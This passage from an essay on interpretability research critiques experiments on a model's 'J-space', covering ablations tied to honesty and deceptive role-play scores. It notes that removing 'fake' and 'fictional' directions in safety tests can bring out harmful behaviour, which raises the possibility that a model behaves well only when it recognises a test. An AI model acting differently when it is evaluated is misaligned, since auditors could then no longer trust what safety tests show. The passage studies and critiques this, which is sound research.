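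To test the explanation, the researchers removed 176 J-space directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly". The trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25, so nearly all of the improvement depended on those directions. A second test, on deceptive role-play, gave weaker support. Training had lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. After the researchers removed a similar set of directions, the untrained model scored 0.48 and the trained one 0.23. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement must have come from something else.

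Gurnee and colleagues also use the lens in safety tests. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appear in the J-space during a test, and removing them can bring out new harmful behaviour. An auditor might conclude that the model had behaved well only because it recognised the test. An ontic theorist would first want evidence that the directions for these words represent being in a test, and that removing them doesn't cause the harmful behaviour by damaging something else. Removing the same directions in real conversations, where there is no test to recognise, would help to show whether such damage is the cause.

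For the larger claim, an ontic theorist would need to know that the J-space is a unit in the network and not a product of the lens. Researchers could build two small networks, one with a shared workspace and one without, and check whether the lens distinguishes them. They could also look for the same boundaries with a method that doesn't start from words, since the basic lens can't label concepts that take more than one token. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss findings that Anthropic added while the two were writing, partly in response to their questions. Such criticism can improve a study, but an ontic theorist would also want outside groups to repeat the main experiments on models with public weights.

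An epistemic theorist who requires accuracy would ask for the same evidence and for signs that the account improves people's understanding. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet say in advance whether an arbitrary task will need the J-space. Researchers could test whether the workspace account helps by describing it to one group of readers, showing another group only the experimental results, and asking both to predict which new tasks the model will fail without its J-space. If the first group did no better, the account would have made the results feel familiar without helping readers understand the model.
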